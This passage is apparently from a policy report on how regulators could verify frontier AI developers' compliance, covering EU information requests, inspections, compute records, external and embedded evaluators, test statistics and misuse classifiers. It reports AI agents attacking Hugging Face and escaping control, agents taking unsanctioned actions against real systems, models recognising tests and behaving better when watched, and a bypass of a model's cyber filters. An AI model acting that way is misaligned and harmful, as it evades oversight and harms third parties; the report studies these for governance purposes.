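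The second disagreement is about whether companies had to answer the August requests. Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information", but that title did not make them optional. Mondaq explains that under the Act's rules for AI systems (finished products such as a chatbot), a company may ignore a simple request and has to answer only one issued by formal decision. The rules for models make no such distinction. The European Commission's *Article 91*, the official text of the provision, says that the provider "shall supply the information requested". Agence Europe reported that Virkkunen had also said beforehand that answering would become mandatory in August 2026.

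Article 91 requires each request to state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. A company may reply through its lawyers but stays responsible for what they write. Mondaq puts the maximum fine under Article 101 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for either a bad answer or no answer. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

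A developer can answer the Office truthfully and still reveal little. "We monitor all agentic use with automated classifiers" could describe a system that catches nearly everything or very little. The Office's staff have to know enough to ask for the error rate, and they have more than 30 sets of replies to read. Agence Europe reported, before the Office's enforcement powers began, that about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

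Beyond the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, the Commission may demand only information it needs to assess compliance with the Act. A company that believes the Act does not cover an unreleased model could argue that questions about that model exceed this limit. The dispute over internal testing would then become part of the investigation.

### From questions to a possible investigation

Virkkunen told Diário de Notícias that all the companies replied to the August safety questions (*Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*). On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models. The Commission's page on the panel also lists recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving their successors) among the topics.

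On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. The Commission was still asking for these basic facts nearly four months after the Hugging Face attack. The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The press had been writing about an EU investigation since October, but no formal proceedings had yet begun.

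### Subpoenas

A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or give testimony, and a court can punish those who disobey. Many US state attorneys general can issue one, or a similar civil demand, before deciding whether to sue. ECO quotes Virkkunen as saying in November that several US states were also investigating the summer's incidents.

A subpoena can force a company to hand over material it would leave out of a written answer, such as messages in which an engineer warned that a test environment had internet access. It can also require that engineer to testify under oath, which helps when there are few written records. The company could still destroy documents before handing them over, but doing so after a subpoena arrives can be a crime, which makes concealment riskier.

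The main weakness is delay. Lawyers can argue for months about the scope of a demand and which messages are confidential legal advice, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Investigators also tend to work in secret. California's attorney general would not confirm whether his office was examining the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Secrecy protects companies from damaging rumours, but it can also keep one state from sharing information that another needs.

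### Inspections

An on-site inspector can see things a company would not think to write down, such as who can access the model weights, whether the test machines are disconnected from the internet, and whether anyone reads the alerts. The developer does not control what the inspector notices, although it may have time to change things before an announced visit.

The EU's AI Office can interview people and inspect premises when it investigates AI systems under its exclusive supervision, including those built by the same company as the underlying model, according to a Mondaq article. For the models themselves, the article describes only evaluations and requests for information. Officials could apparently inspect OpenAI's offices over a chatbot but not over the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

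Other fields have gone further. American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since 1978, Scher notes. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, though no member has ever used this right.

A careless or dishonest inspector could also leak trade secrets or model weights. Scher proposes automated code review as a partial solution. An AI system would read the developer's code and report to human inspectors only whether it had found anything forbidden. The inspectors would have to make sure that the system saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

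### Computing records

Every large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks and uses a lot of electricity. Records of chip use show when a run took place and roughly how big it was, which is often enough to tell whether a compute threshold applied. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company also has its own records, which the developer can't easily alter. For a developer that owns its data centres, the electricity supplier's bills may be the only outside check.

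The records are much less useful for determining what the chips were used for. A busy chip could be training a new model, running an existing one for customers or testing a forbidden method. Patterns in power draw and memory traffic give some clues, and cloud companies already offer tools that detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. But Scher thinks methods for verifying how chips are used are among those that most need further research. He also mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of a developer's code, which would make later changes detectable but could not show whether the developer had entered all of its code.

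### Three channels that share one weakness

Suppose a breach has a 20% chance of coming to light through an incident report, a 10% chance through a whistleblower and a 30% chance through a request for information. (The figures are invented.) If the three channels are independent, so that a miss by one tells us nothing about the others, all three miss the breach with probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7. The chance that at least one catches it is:

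P(detection) = 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.496

That is about 50%, well above the figure for the best single channel. But the channels may all depend on the developer's logs. The company can report only what its logs record, the whistleblower probably learned of the breach from the logs, and the legal team consults them when it answers the request.

Suppose, then, that the logs capture half of all breaches and that no channel can find an unlogged one. To keep their overall rates of 20%, 10% and 30%, the channels must catch 40%, 20% and 60% of the logged breaches. The calculation becomes:

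P(detection) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.404

The chance of finding a breach has fallen to about 40%, although each channel's own rate is unchanged. If the logs captured only 30% of breaches, the request for information would have to reveal every logged breach to keep its 30% rate. The other two channels would then add nothing, so the total would also be 30%. If the authority had instead estimated the original three rates from cases with complete logs, its true chance with logs that capture half of breaches would be half of 49.6%, or about 25%.

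The same arithmetic helps in choosing which channel to add. In the 40% case, a fourth channel with a 30% success rate raises detection to about 46% if it also relies on the logs, and to about 58% if it is independent of them.

Hugging Face was an independent channel of this kind, since it disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Cloud companies' records and inspectors' observations could serve the same purpose. But many breaches have no outside victim. If a developer skips a required test or gives an internal model too much access, people outside the company may not be affected until much later.

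### What outsiders could verify about internal work

Rules on research and internal use are the hardest to check because the forbidden activity may take place entirely inside the company. Scher's paper, the most detailed treatment of the problem, examines how governments could verify an international ban on some kinds of AI research and lists 28 methods. Many of them would also suit a national rule. Scher writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligent AI.

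Outsiders could verify large training runs fairly well. They could match chip records against declared runs, ask what each unexplained block of computing was for, and review the training code for methods the developer had not declared. They could also check rules about staff procedures to some degree. If the law said that no agent may start a training run without human approval, an auditor could sample runs and look for a named person's approval of each. This would catch carelessness, but it would catch deliberate evasion only if the list of runs came from somewhere the developer couldn't edit.

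Sworn statements could be a low-cost additional check. Scher suggests that five or more employees from different divisions regularly attest that no forbidden research is under way, much as American chief executives must certify their companies' accounts. He concedes that the statements would do little against a determined and well-organised violator, but they would at least make several people personally answerable for a lie.

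Small experiments largely escape detection. Scher cites an investigation which found that researchers had developed about half of the technical advances behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight high-end chips, or around 10^21 operations. This number of operations is one hundred-thousandth of California's threshold, and eight chips would complete them in under four days at 4 × 10^14 operations per chip per second. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world. At a developer that runs many thousands of chips, an experiment of this size would be easy to overlook even with full access to the records.

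Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer usually has to test them at a scale large enough to appear in chip records. An authority that misses the invention of a forbidden method might therefore still catch its use in a frontier model.

Automated research could weaken that second chance, because a model can propose ideas, write code and analyse results on relatively few chips. Software could screen everything the model reads and writes for forbidden work, and developers already screen customers' requests in a similar way. But users can disguise a task, and the developer would have to prove to outsiders that the screening covered every copy of the model. Monitoring employees' devices and conversations closely enough to catch what the screening misses would raise serious privacy problems, and Scher warns that governments could misuse such tools for political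 repression.

An authority that can't see the research could look for its results. If a developer has agreed to stop certain work and its models keep improving faster than the declared methods would explain, the declaration is probably incomplete. Researchers are poor at predicting how much a change in training will improve a model, so a surprising gain would justify further questions but wouldn't prove a breach. The authority would also need access to the model, including versions the developer hasn't released.

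## Testing a model the developer has built

An authority with access to a model can find out what the model does without relying on the developer's account. The result still depends on choices about the test, and the developer makes most of them under most current arrangements.

### Who designs and runs the test

The developer's own staff are the obvious testers because they can start months before release, know how they trained the model, and don't have to share secrets with outsiders. After testing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) that the model had no new worrying traits and was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Comparing a new model with an old one saves time, but any error in the first assessment carries over into the second.

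Outside testers bring specialist knowledge and different ideas about what could go wrong. A government can also base tests on attacks that only its intelligence agencies know about. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, told Cybersecurity Dive that "capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them". A threat model is an account of who might attack and how.

Outside evaluators may want to keep their questions secret so that the developer can't train the model on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. But this secrecy also prevents the developer from pointing out faulty questions.

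Each extra tester also adds risk. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases, across ten evaluation runs, of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which was for public models, and had later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. So a developer has a legitimate reason to limit who handles an unreleased model, even if the limit also serves its own interests.

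### Which version, what access and how long

A tester can examine the product that customers will get, or a version with weaker safeguards. Testing the product shows what an ordinary user could do with the model, while testing the weakened version shows what someone could do after stealing the model or finding a working jailbreak.

METR (2026) tested both kinds when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint (the model as saved after training), a "railfree" version, and the raw chain of thought (the text the model writes to reason before it answers). A chain of thought may show that the model noticed the test or considered cheating, even if its answer shows no sign of either.

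METR had this access through an API, a connection for sending prompts to a model on the developer's servers. An API protects the developer's secrets, but testers can't inspect the training data or confirm which version of the model they are testing. In October METR proposed that outsiders who run experiments on unreleased models should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee doing similar work, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). But giving outsiders more access also increases what a competitor could learn from a leak.

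Some external testers have had no access to a model before release, some less than a week, and some more than 20 working days. A Senate proposal would require access 45 days before release. Long tests take up the developer's staff time and can delay a launch, but they sometimes reveal flaws that short ones miss. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an example from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and at first thought that attackers couldn't exploit them. After further analysis, it combined them with a method for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time.

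Too little time also lowers the quality of the analysis. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack initially had two days at OpenAI's offices, and six in total after being invited back twice. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they called significantly worse than human researchers'.

### Who sees the result and what a failure triggers

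METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers can't know what the team would have refused to approve. Some secrecy is reasonable because a full account of a successful attack would help others repeat it. An authority could receive the full report and let the developer redact only the public version.

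In most places, a failed test has no consequences unless the developer decides that it should. OpenAI's board has a safety committee that can delay releases. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's governance, committee chair Zico Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. The campaign notes that it lacks details of when and why the committee used these powers.

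Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own and found that almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings. Only the EU imposed a binding evaluation duty on model developers.

A legislature could automatically bar a model from the market if it scores above a stated level on a cyberattack test. Developers would know the rule in advance, and officials would have less room to yield to pressure. But a badly designed test would block a harmless model, and developers would have more reason to train for the test. The law could instead hold the model back automatically until an official decides in writing, within a fixed period, whether to allow its release.

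### Three arrangements compared

| | Developer self-testing | Voluntary UK and US government testing | Article 92 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designs and runs the test | The developer | The government institute | The Commission or experts it appoints |
| Version and access | The developer decides | Whatever the developer agrees to provide | What the Commission requests, including source code |
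| Timing | The developer decides | Often before release, by agreement | When the legal grounds exist |
| Who sees the result | The developer, which publishes a report | The institute and the developer; the public sees part | The Commission |
| What a failure triggers | Whatever the developer decides | Nothing the institute can compel | Possible corrective measures or market restrictions |
| Penalty for refusing access | None | None | A fine |

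Voluntary testing has given governments experience with unreleased models. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, and that CAISI has since completed more than 40 evaluations. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in 2026. Developers sometimes reduce a model's safeguards so that CAISI can look for national security risks, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. They might be less willing to do this for an agency that could block the release.

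A developer can legally decline testing or offer a weaker version of its model. The arrangement also depends on the staff of the US testing agency. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* described the agency as fragile and noted that its head had resigned after three months.

In August 2026 the White House added a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyberattack skills. Developers may give federal agencies early access to such models, but the evaluation standards are classified, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The executive order behind the framework requires protection for the developer's trade secrets. It also rules out mandatory licensing or approval and gives the government no power to delay a release, as CADE Project's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking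 tests for frontier models* explains. Classification makes it harder to train a model for the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the thresholds are sensible or whether officials apply them equally to every company.

The EU can compel developers to give access to their models for evaluation. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the developer's answers to a request for information are insufficient to judge compliance, or if the Office is investigating systemic risks at EU level, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may then appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Its request must give the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the fine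 for refusing. Before asking for access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

Article 92 lets officials check a vague answer against the model itself. It does not require them to test every model, and it sets no deadline for testing. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 doesn't mention release, so a developer could challenge a request to evaluate an unreleased model with arguments that lawyers already make about such models. As of early December 2026, the Commission had not used this power on OpenAI or Anthropic.

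### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose testers give a model n tasks and it never misbehaves. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of a perfect record is:

P(no failures) = (1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%. With any higher failure rate, a perfect record would occur less than one time in twenty. For small p the solution is:

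p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If a model completes 100 test runs without failing, testers can rule out a failure rate above about 3%. With 3,000 such runs, they can rule out a rate above 0.1%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, or about 47,000 in total if the model fails once.

Such low failure rates matter because people use these models so much. A hypothetical model that carried out 5 million tasks a day and failed once in 10,000 would fail 500 times a day. Testing for such rare failures is slow when the tasks are long. If each run took eight hours, 1,000 copies of the model working in parallel would need ten days to finish 30,000 runs, which is longer than some external testers have had in total.

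The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, and they rarely are. Testers usually write a limited number of scenarios and run each many times. If the model behaves well in one run of a scenario, it will probably behave well in the next. Statisticians estimate how many independent runs a clustered sample is worth with:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 100 scenarios, 300 runs each and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 30,000 runs provide about as much information as 970 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1 in 320. Adding new scenarios would help far more than repeating the existing ones.

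Even thousands of varied scenarios would not be a random sample of real use, because customers connect models to tools and data that the testers never thought of. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results are very hard to generalize beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluations at Stanford, added that moving from one model to many interacting agents introduces more sources of variation.

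Attackers' prompts differ even more from a random sample, because attackers search for a prompt that works and then reuse it. A jailbreak that testers would find once in 10,000 random attempts works far more often for someone who already knows it. For deliberate misuse, measuring how long skilled attackers need to break the safeguards is more informative.

### When the model recognises the test

Volkswagen programmed cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. An AI model can learn to recognise a test and behave better during it without anyone intending this.

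Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models in a simulated AI company, each as a research assistant with chances to sabotage safety research. They also studied evaluation awareness by examining both how inclined and how able the models were to distinguish tests from real use. The difference matters because a model may be able to recognise a test and never mention it.

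Anthropic counts how often a model says that it is being tested, and this measure improved from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. But other analysis, inside and outside the company, suggested that Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use without saying so. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes this finding and argues that models should mention tests more often as they get better at noticing them, then less often once they are clever enough to keep quiet. If he is right, a falling count could mean either that the model notices fewer tests or that it mentions fewer of the ones it notices.

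This awareness can weaken the 3/n bound considerably. If a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does, only 3,000 of 30,000 clean runs are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks it isn't being tested. The bound for that behaviour is then 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If the model recognises every test, the clean runs provide no bound. Testers can't easily correct for this, because they don't know what percentage of tests the model recognises.

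An authority setting a pass mark should therefore treat good and bad results differently. If a model attacks a forbidden target during a test, the failure is real whether or not the model suspected it was being tested. A clean record is weaker evidence, so the authority should combine it with logs of how the model behaved in real internal use and with safeguards that would work even if the model misbehaved. On tests of skill, a low score should count only if the testers can show they tried hard to bring out the model's full ability.

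Setting a pass mark for how often a model mentions that it is being tested would be a mistake. A developer could meet it by training the model not to mention tests, and testers would lose a useful warning.

### When the model changes after the test

A clean test record applies only to the version tested. Developers may keep training a model after outsiders have tested a snapshot, and after release they can replace its filters, connect new tools or rewrite its standing instructions. Any of these changes could alter its behaviour. Strictly speaking, 30,000 clean runs of the June version put no bound on the July version's failure rate unless the two behave alike, which a new test would have to show.

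Repeating the full test after every change would be too slow, especially when the change fixes a security flaw. A shorter test can still catch a large deterioration. For example, 300 runs without a failure would rule out a failure rate above 1% with about 95% confidence, but they would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs. A workable rule might require a full retest after further training or the addition of a major new tool, and a short one after smaller changes. It might also let the developer install urgent fixes first and test them afterwards. The rule would have to define these categories, because developers would otherwise tend to classify most changes as small.

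Some proposals in Congress would require continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, according to AP. Continuous evaluation suits models better than a single test before release because models change. It could also cover a developer's internal use of a model before release, when a test timed to the release date would come too late.

### When the developer chooses and pays

An external evaluator tests the model, while an auditor checks whether the developer follows a rule or its own safety framework. Both have a conflict of interest if the developer hires them, because they could lose the next contract if they write a harsh report. The developer can also choose the most lenient candidate, and then it doesn't need to pressure them later.

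Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, shows the difficulty of keeping evaluators independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the principle that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

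An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still depends on the developer for access. METR has other funding, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out of a pilot with four developers, METR wrote that it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. According to a reader's comment below the report, METR acknowledges in a footnote that companies could leave the process silently, that it was slow to contest redactions, and that it held back unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. METR stood by its conclusions and called for clearer disclosure standards. Its candour helps readers judge the report, but they can't tell which unflattering claims are missing.

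The simplest solution is for the authority to choose the evaluator and pay it from a levy on developers. The evaluator would then have to please the authority rather than the developer, which is a smaller problem as long as the authority wants accurate results.

### Audits in Illinois and a registry in California

Illinois's annual audits are the strongest remedy so far, but they don't start until 2028. Developers must publish summaries of the audits, which MINT Research describes as compliance audits. An auditor would check, for instance, whether the company ran the tests promised in its framework, and might well give a good report to a company that faithfully ran weak tests. The law also lets the developer commission the auditor, so the conflict of interest remains. Since large developers release several models a year, an annual audit will partly cover models that customers no longer use.

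California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would create a state registry of AI auditors. A registry makes it easier to find out who audited whom and to notice when an auditor keeps approving companies that later have serious incidents. It would be more useful if the state could also remove bad auditors from it, but registered auditors would still depend on their clients for fees.

### How far the embedded evaluators have got

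In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators could follow a model through training and question the people who built it. Both companies also signed the White House accord, in which they voluntarily pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR.

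By 15 October Anthropic had already gone further, giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but may require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing what they covered. Other evaluators get less access. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest of three access tiers and needs approval to publish.

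OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table shows what each will examine.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether safeguards would detect it | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
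| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run; a second assessment is still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

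OpenAI's terms for embedded evaluators protect their independence in some ways and limit it in others. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and may explain publicly how any limits affected its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing and workspace costs. Transluce can examine at least one internal-only model and will give its unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for further access, but Transluce may publish which requests OpenAI refused.

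Transluce itself states that this access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made the same criticism of the whole programme in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint about management would probably hesitate to contact Apollo.

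OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. These are reasonable points about a first attempt, and four competent groups will see material that outsiders have rarely seen. But two months earlier, OpenAI had promised "employee-like access". Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators until the company fired him, said it had overpromised and was quietly withdrawing the promise. He has a dispute with the company, but the published terms support what he says about access.

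thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out another omission: none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That is an auditor's job, and in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex it was exactly what outsiders could not settle. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would also examine how test results inform decisions to release a model.

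## Limiting who may use a model and for what

A model that does badly in a safety test may still be worth giving to some people for some purposes. For example, hospitals and software companies want a model that finds flaws in their systems, but criminals also want one so they can break in. An authority that wants only the defenders to have such a model must rely on a chain of companies to keep the attackers out, because it doesn't deal with users directly.

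### From the authority to the user

An authority might require a developer to stop people from using its model to write attacks on software flaws that nobody has fixed. The developer writes the rule into its terms of use and adds filters. But many customers buy access through a cloud seller such as Amazon or Microsoft, which has to pass the terms on. One of those customers may build the model into a coding tool and sell the tool to a bank, where an engineer types the prohibited request. The developer may be able to read the request without knowing who typed it, while the bank knows its engineer but may not know which model the tool uses.

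*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to business customers, shows how an employee could use a restricted model without choosing it or knowing about it. Some tools switch to the newest model automatically, and some cloud services reroute requests when a model is busy or unavailable.

| | What it can do | What it often doesn't know |
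|---|---|---|
| Developer | Set terms and access tiers, filter requests, keep logs, close accounts | Who is using a business customer's account |
| Cloud seller | Check identity and payment, pass on terms, cut off a customer | Why the customer wants the model |
| Business customer | Decide which staff get access, and set terms for its own users | Which model a bought-in tool uses |

Contract terms are the easiest of these tools to adopt. Anthropic, for instance, prohibits people in China from using its products. A term like this gives the company grounds to close an account, but it doesn't stop someone who lies about where they are.

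Identity checks make lying harder. A payment card shows a billing country, a company register shows that an employer exists, and a passport shows nationality. Checks that reveal more also take more of customers' time, intrude further on their privacy, and leave the developer with more sensitive documents to protect.

A developer can use such checks to sort customers into tiers, as OpenAI did with Astra. Anthropic did the same in June 2026 by releasing one underlying model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong filters against cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

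The filters are mostly classifiers, smaller AI systems that read the conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Monitoring looks for misuse afterwards, across many conversations, and needs stored records. For this reason, Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days with Fable 5, a change that had "real costs for us with customers", according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

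As a last resort, a developer can close a customer's account. In spring 2026, US officials asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos. Anthropic quickly did so, according to a source close to the developer cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Cutting off access was easy because Anthropic knew which organisations had the model.

### Deciding which requests to block

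A classifier needs a more detailed rule than "no cyberattacks". Anthropic has published the four categories that Fable 5's classifiers use:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests that a company orders on itself, writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
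| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs | Allow |

A developer can't enforce a use limit in the high-risk category from the text of requests alone, because a consultant testing a client's systems and a burglar may type the same words. They differ in who they are and who authorised the work, so the use limit needs a distribution rule to support it. Until the developer can check both facts, it has to either refuse both people or help both.

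The low-risk category includes what Anthropic calls a safety margin. The company blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that dangerous ones are less likely to get through. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and users complained.

### The cost of false alarms

Even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Imagine a service that receives 1 million requests a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its classifier catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones:

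True alarms = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

False alarms = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alarm, checking a day's alarms takes about 834 hours, or the full working day of 104 people, and finds roughly ten malicious requests.

Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove 9,000 alarms a day, while catching every malicious request would add only one true alarm every ten days. If a law set only a minimum catch rate, a developer could meet it by flagging nearly everything. The law should limit both kinds of error, or at least require the developer to report both.

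The developer can skip the reviewers and let the classifier block requests automatically. With Fable 5, a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is notified. This makes the service worse for customers, who in the example get a weaker model's answer to 10,000 legitimate requests a day.

Grouping alarms by customer works much better. Suppose the million requests come from 50,000 customers who make 20 each, and the developer investigates anyone with three or more alarms in a day. If false alarms occur at random, an innocent customer has about a 0.1% chance of reaching three, so the developer would investigate about 50 innocent customers. A single attacker who sends all ten malicious requests would almost certainly be investigated too, for a total of about 51 cases, which a small team can handle.

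Some users trigger false alarms more often than others. Someone who tests systems for a living will trigger the classifier every day, and the developer needs to know who that person is to stop investigating. An attacker can also spread ten requests over ten accounts, which will usually keep each account below the limit. Identity checks would help with both problems.

### The order of 12 June 2026

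Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Within days, researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and a seller of its models, found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's filters. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June and added that he was worried about the hacking capabilities of every company's frontier models.

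The next day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a notice that one company now needs an export licence. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before it exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". In export law, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The order therefore covered a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Seattle and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Washington time and had shut both models off for everyone by about 10 pm.

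Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Officials described the order as a last resort. One told Axios that they had spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports a claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more powerful version. Officials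 meant the restriction to be temporary. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, perhaps within weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

Anthropic disputed most of this. A source at the company told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that the government had called at 1 pm and given it 90 minutes to take the models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and nobody had objected. Another source denied that Anthropic had ever refused to fix a fault. The company said it had seen the method used only to find a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

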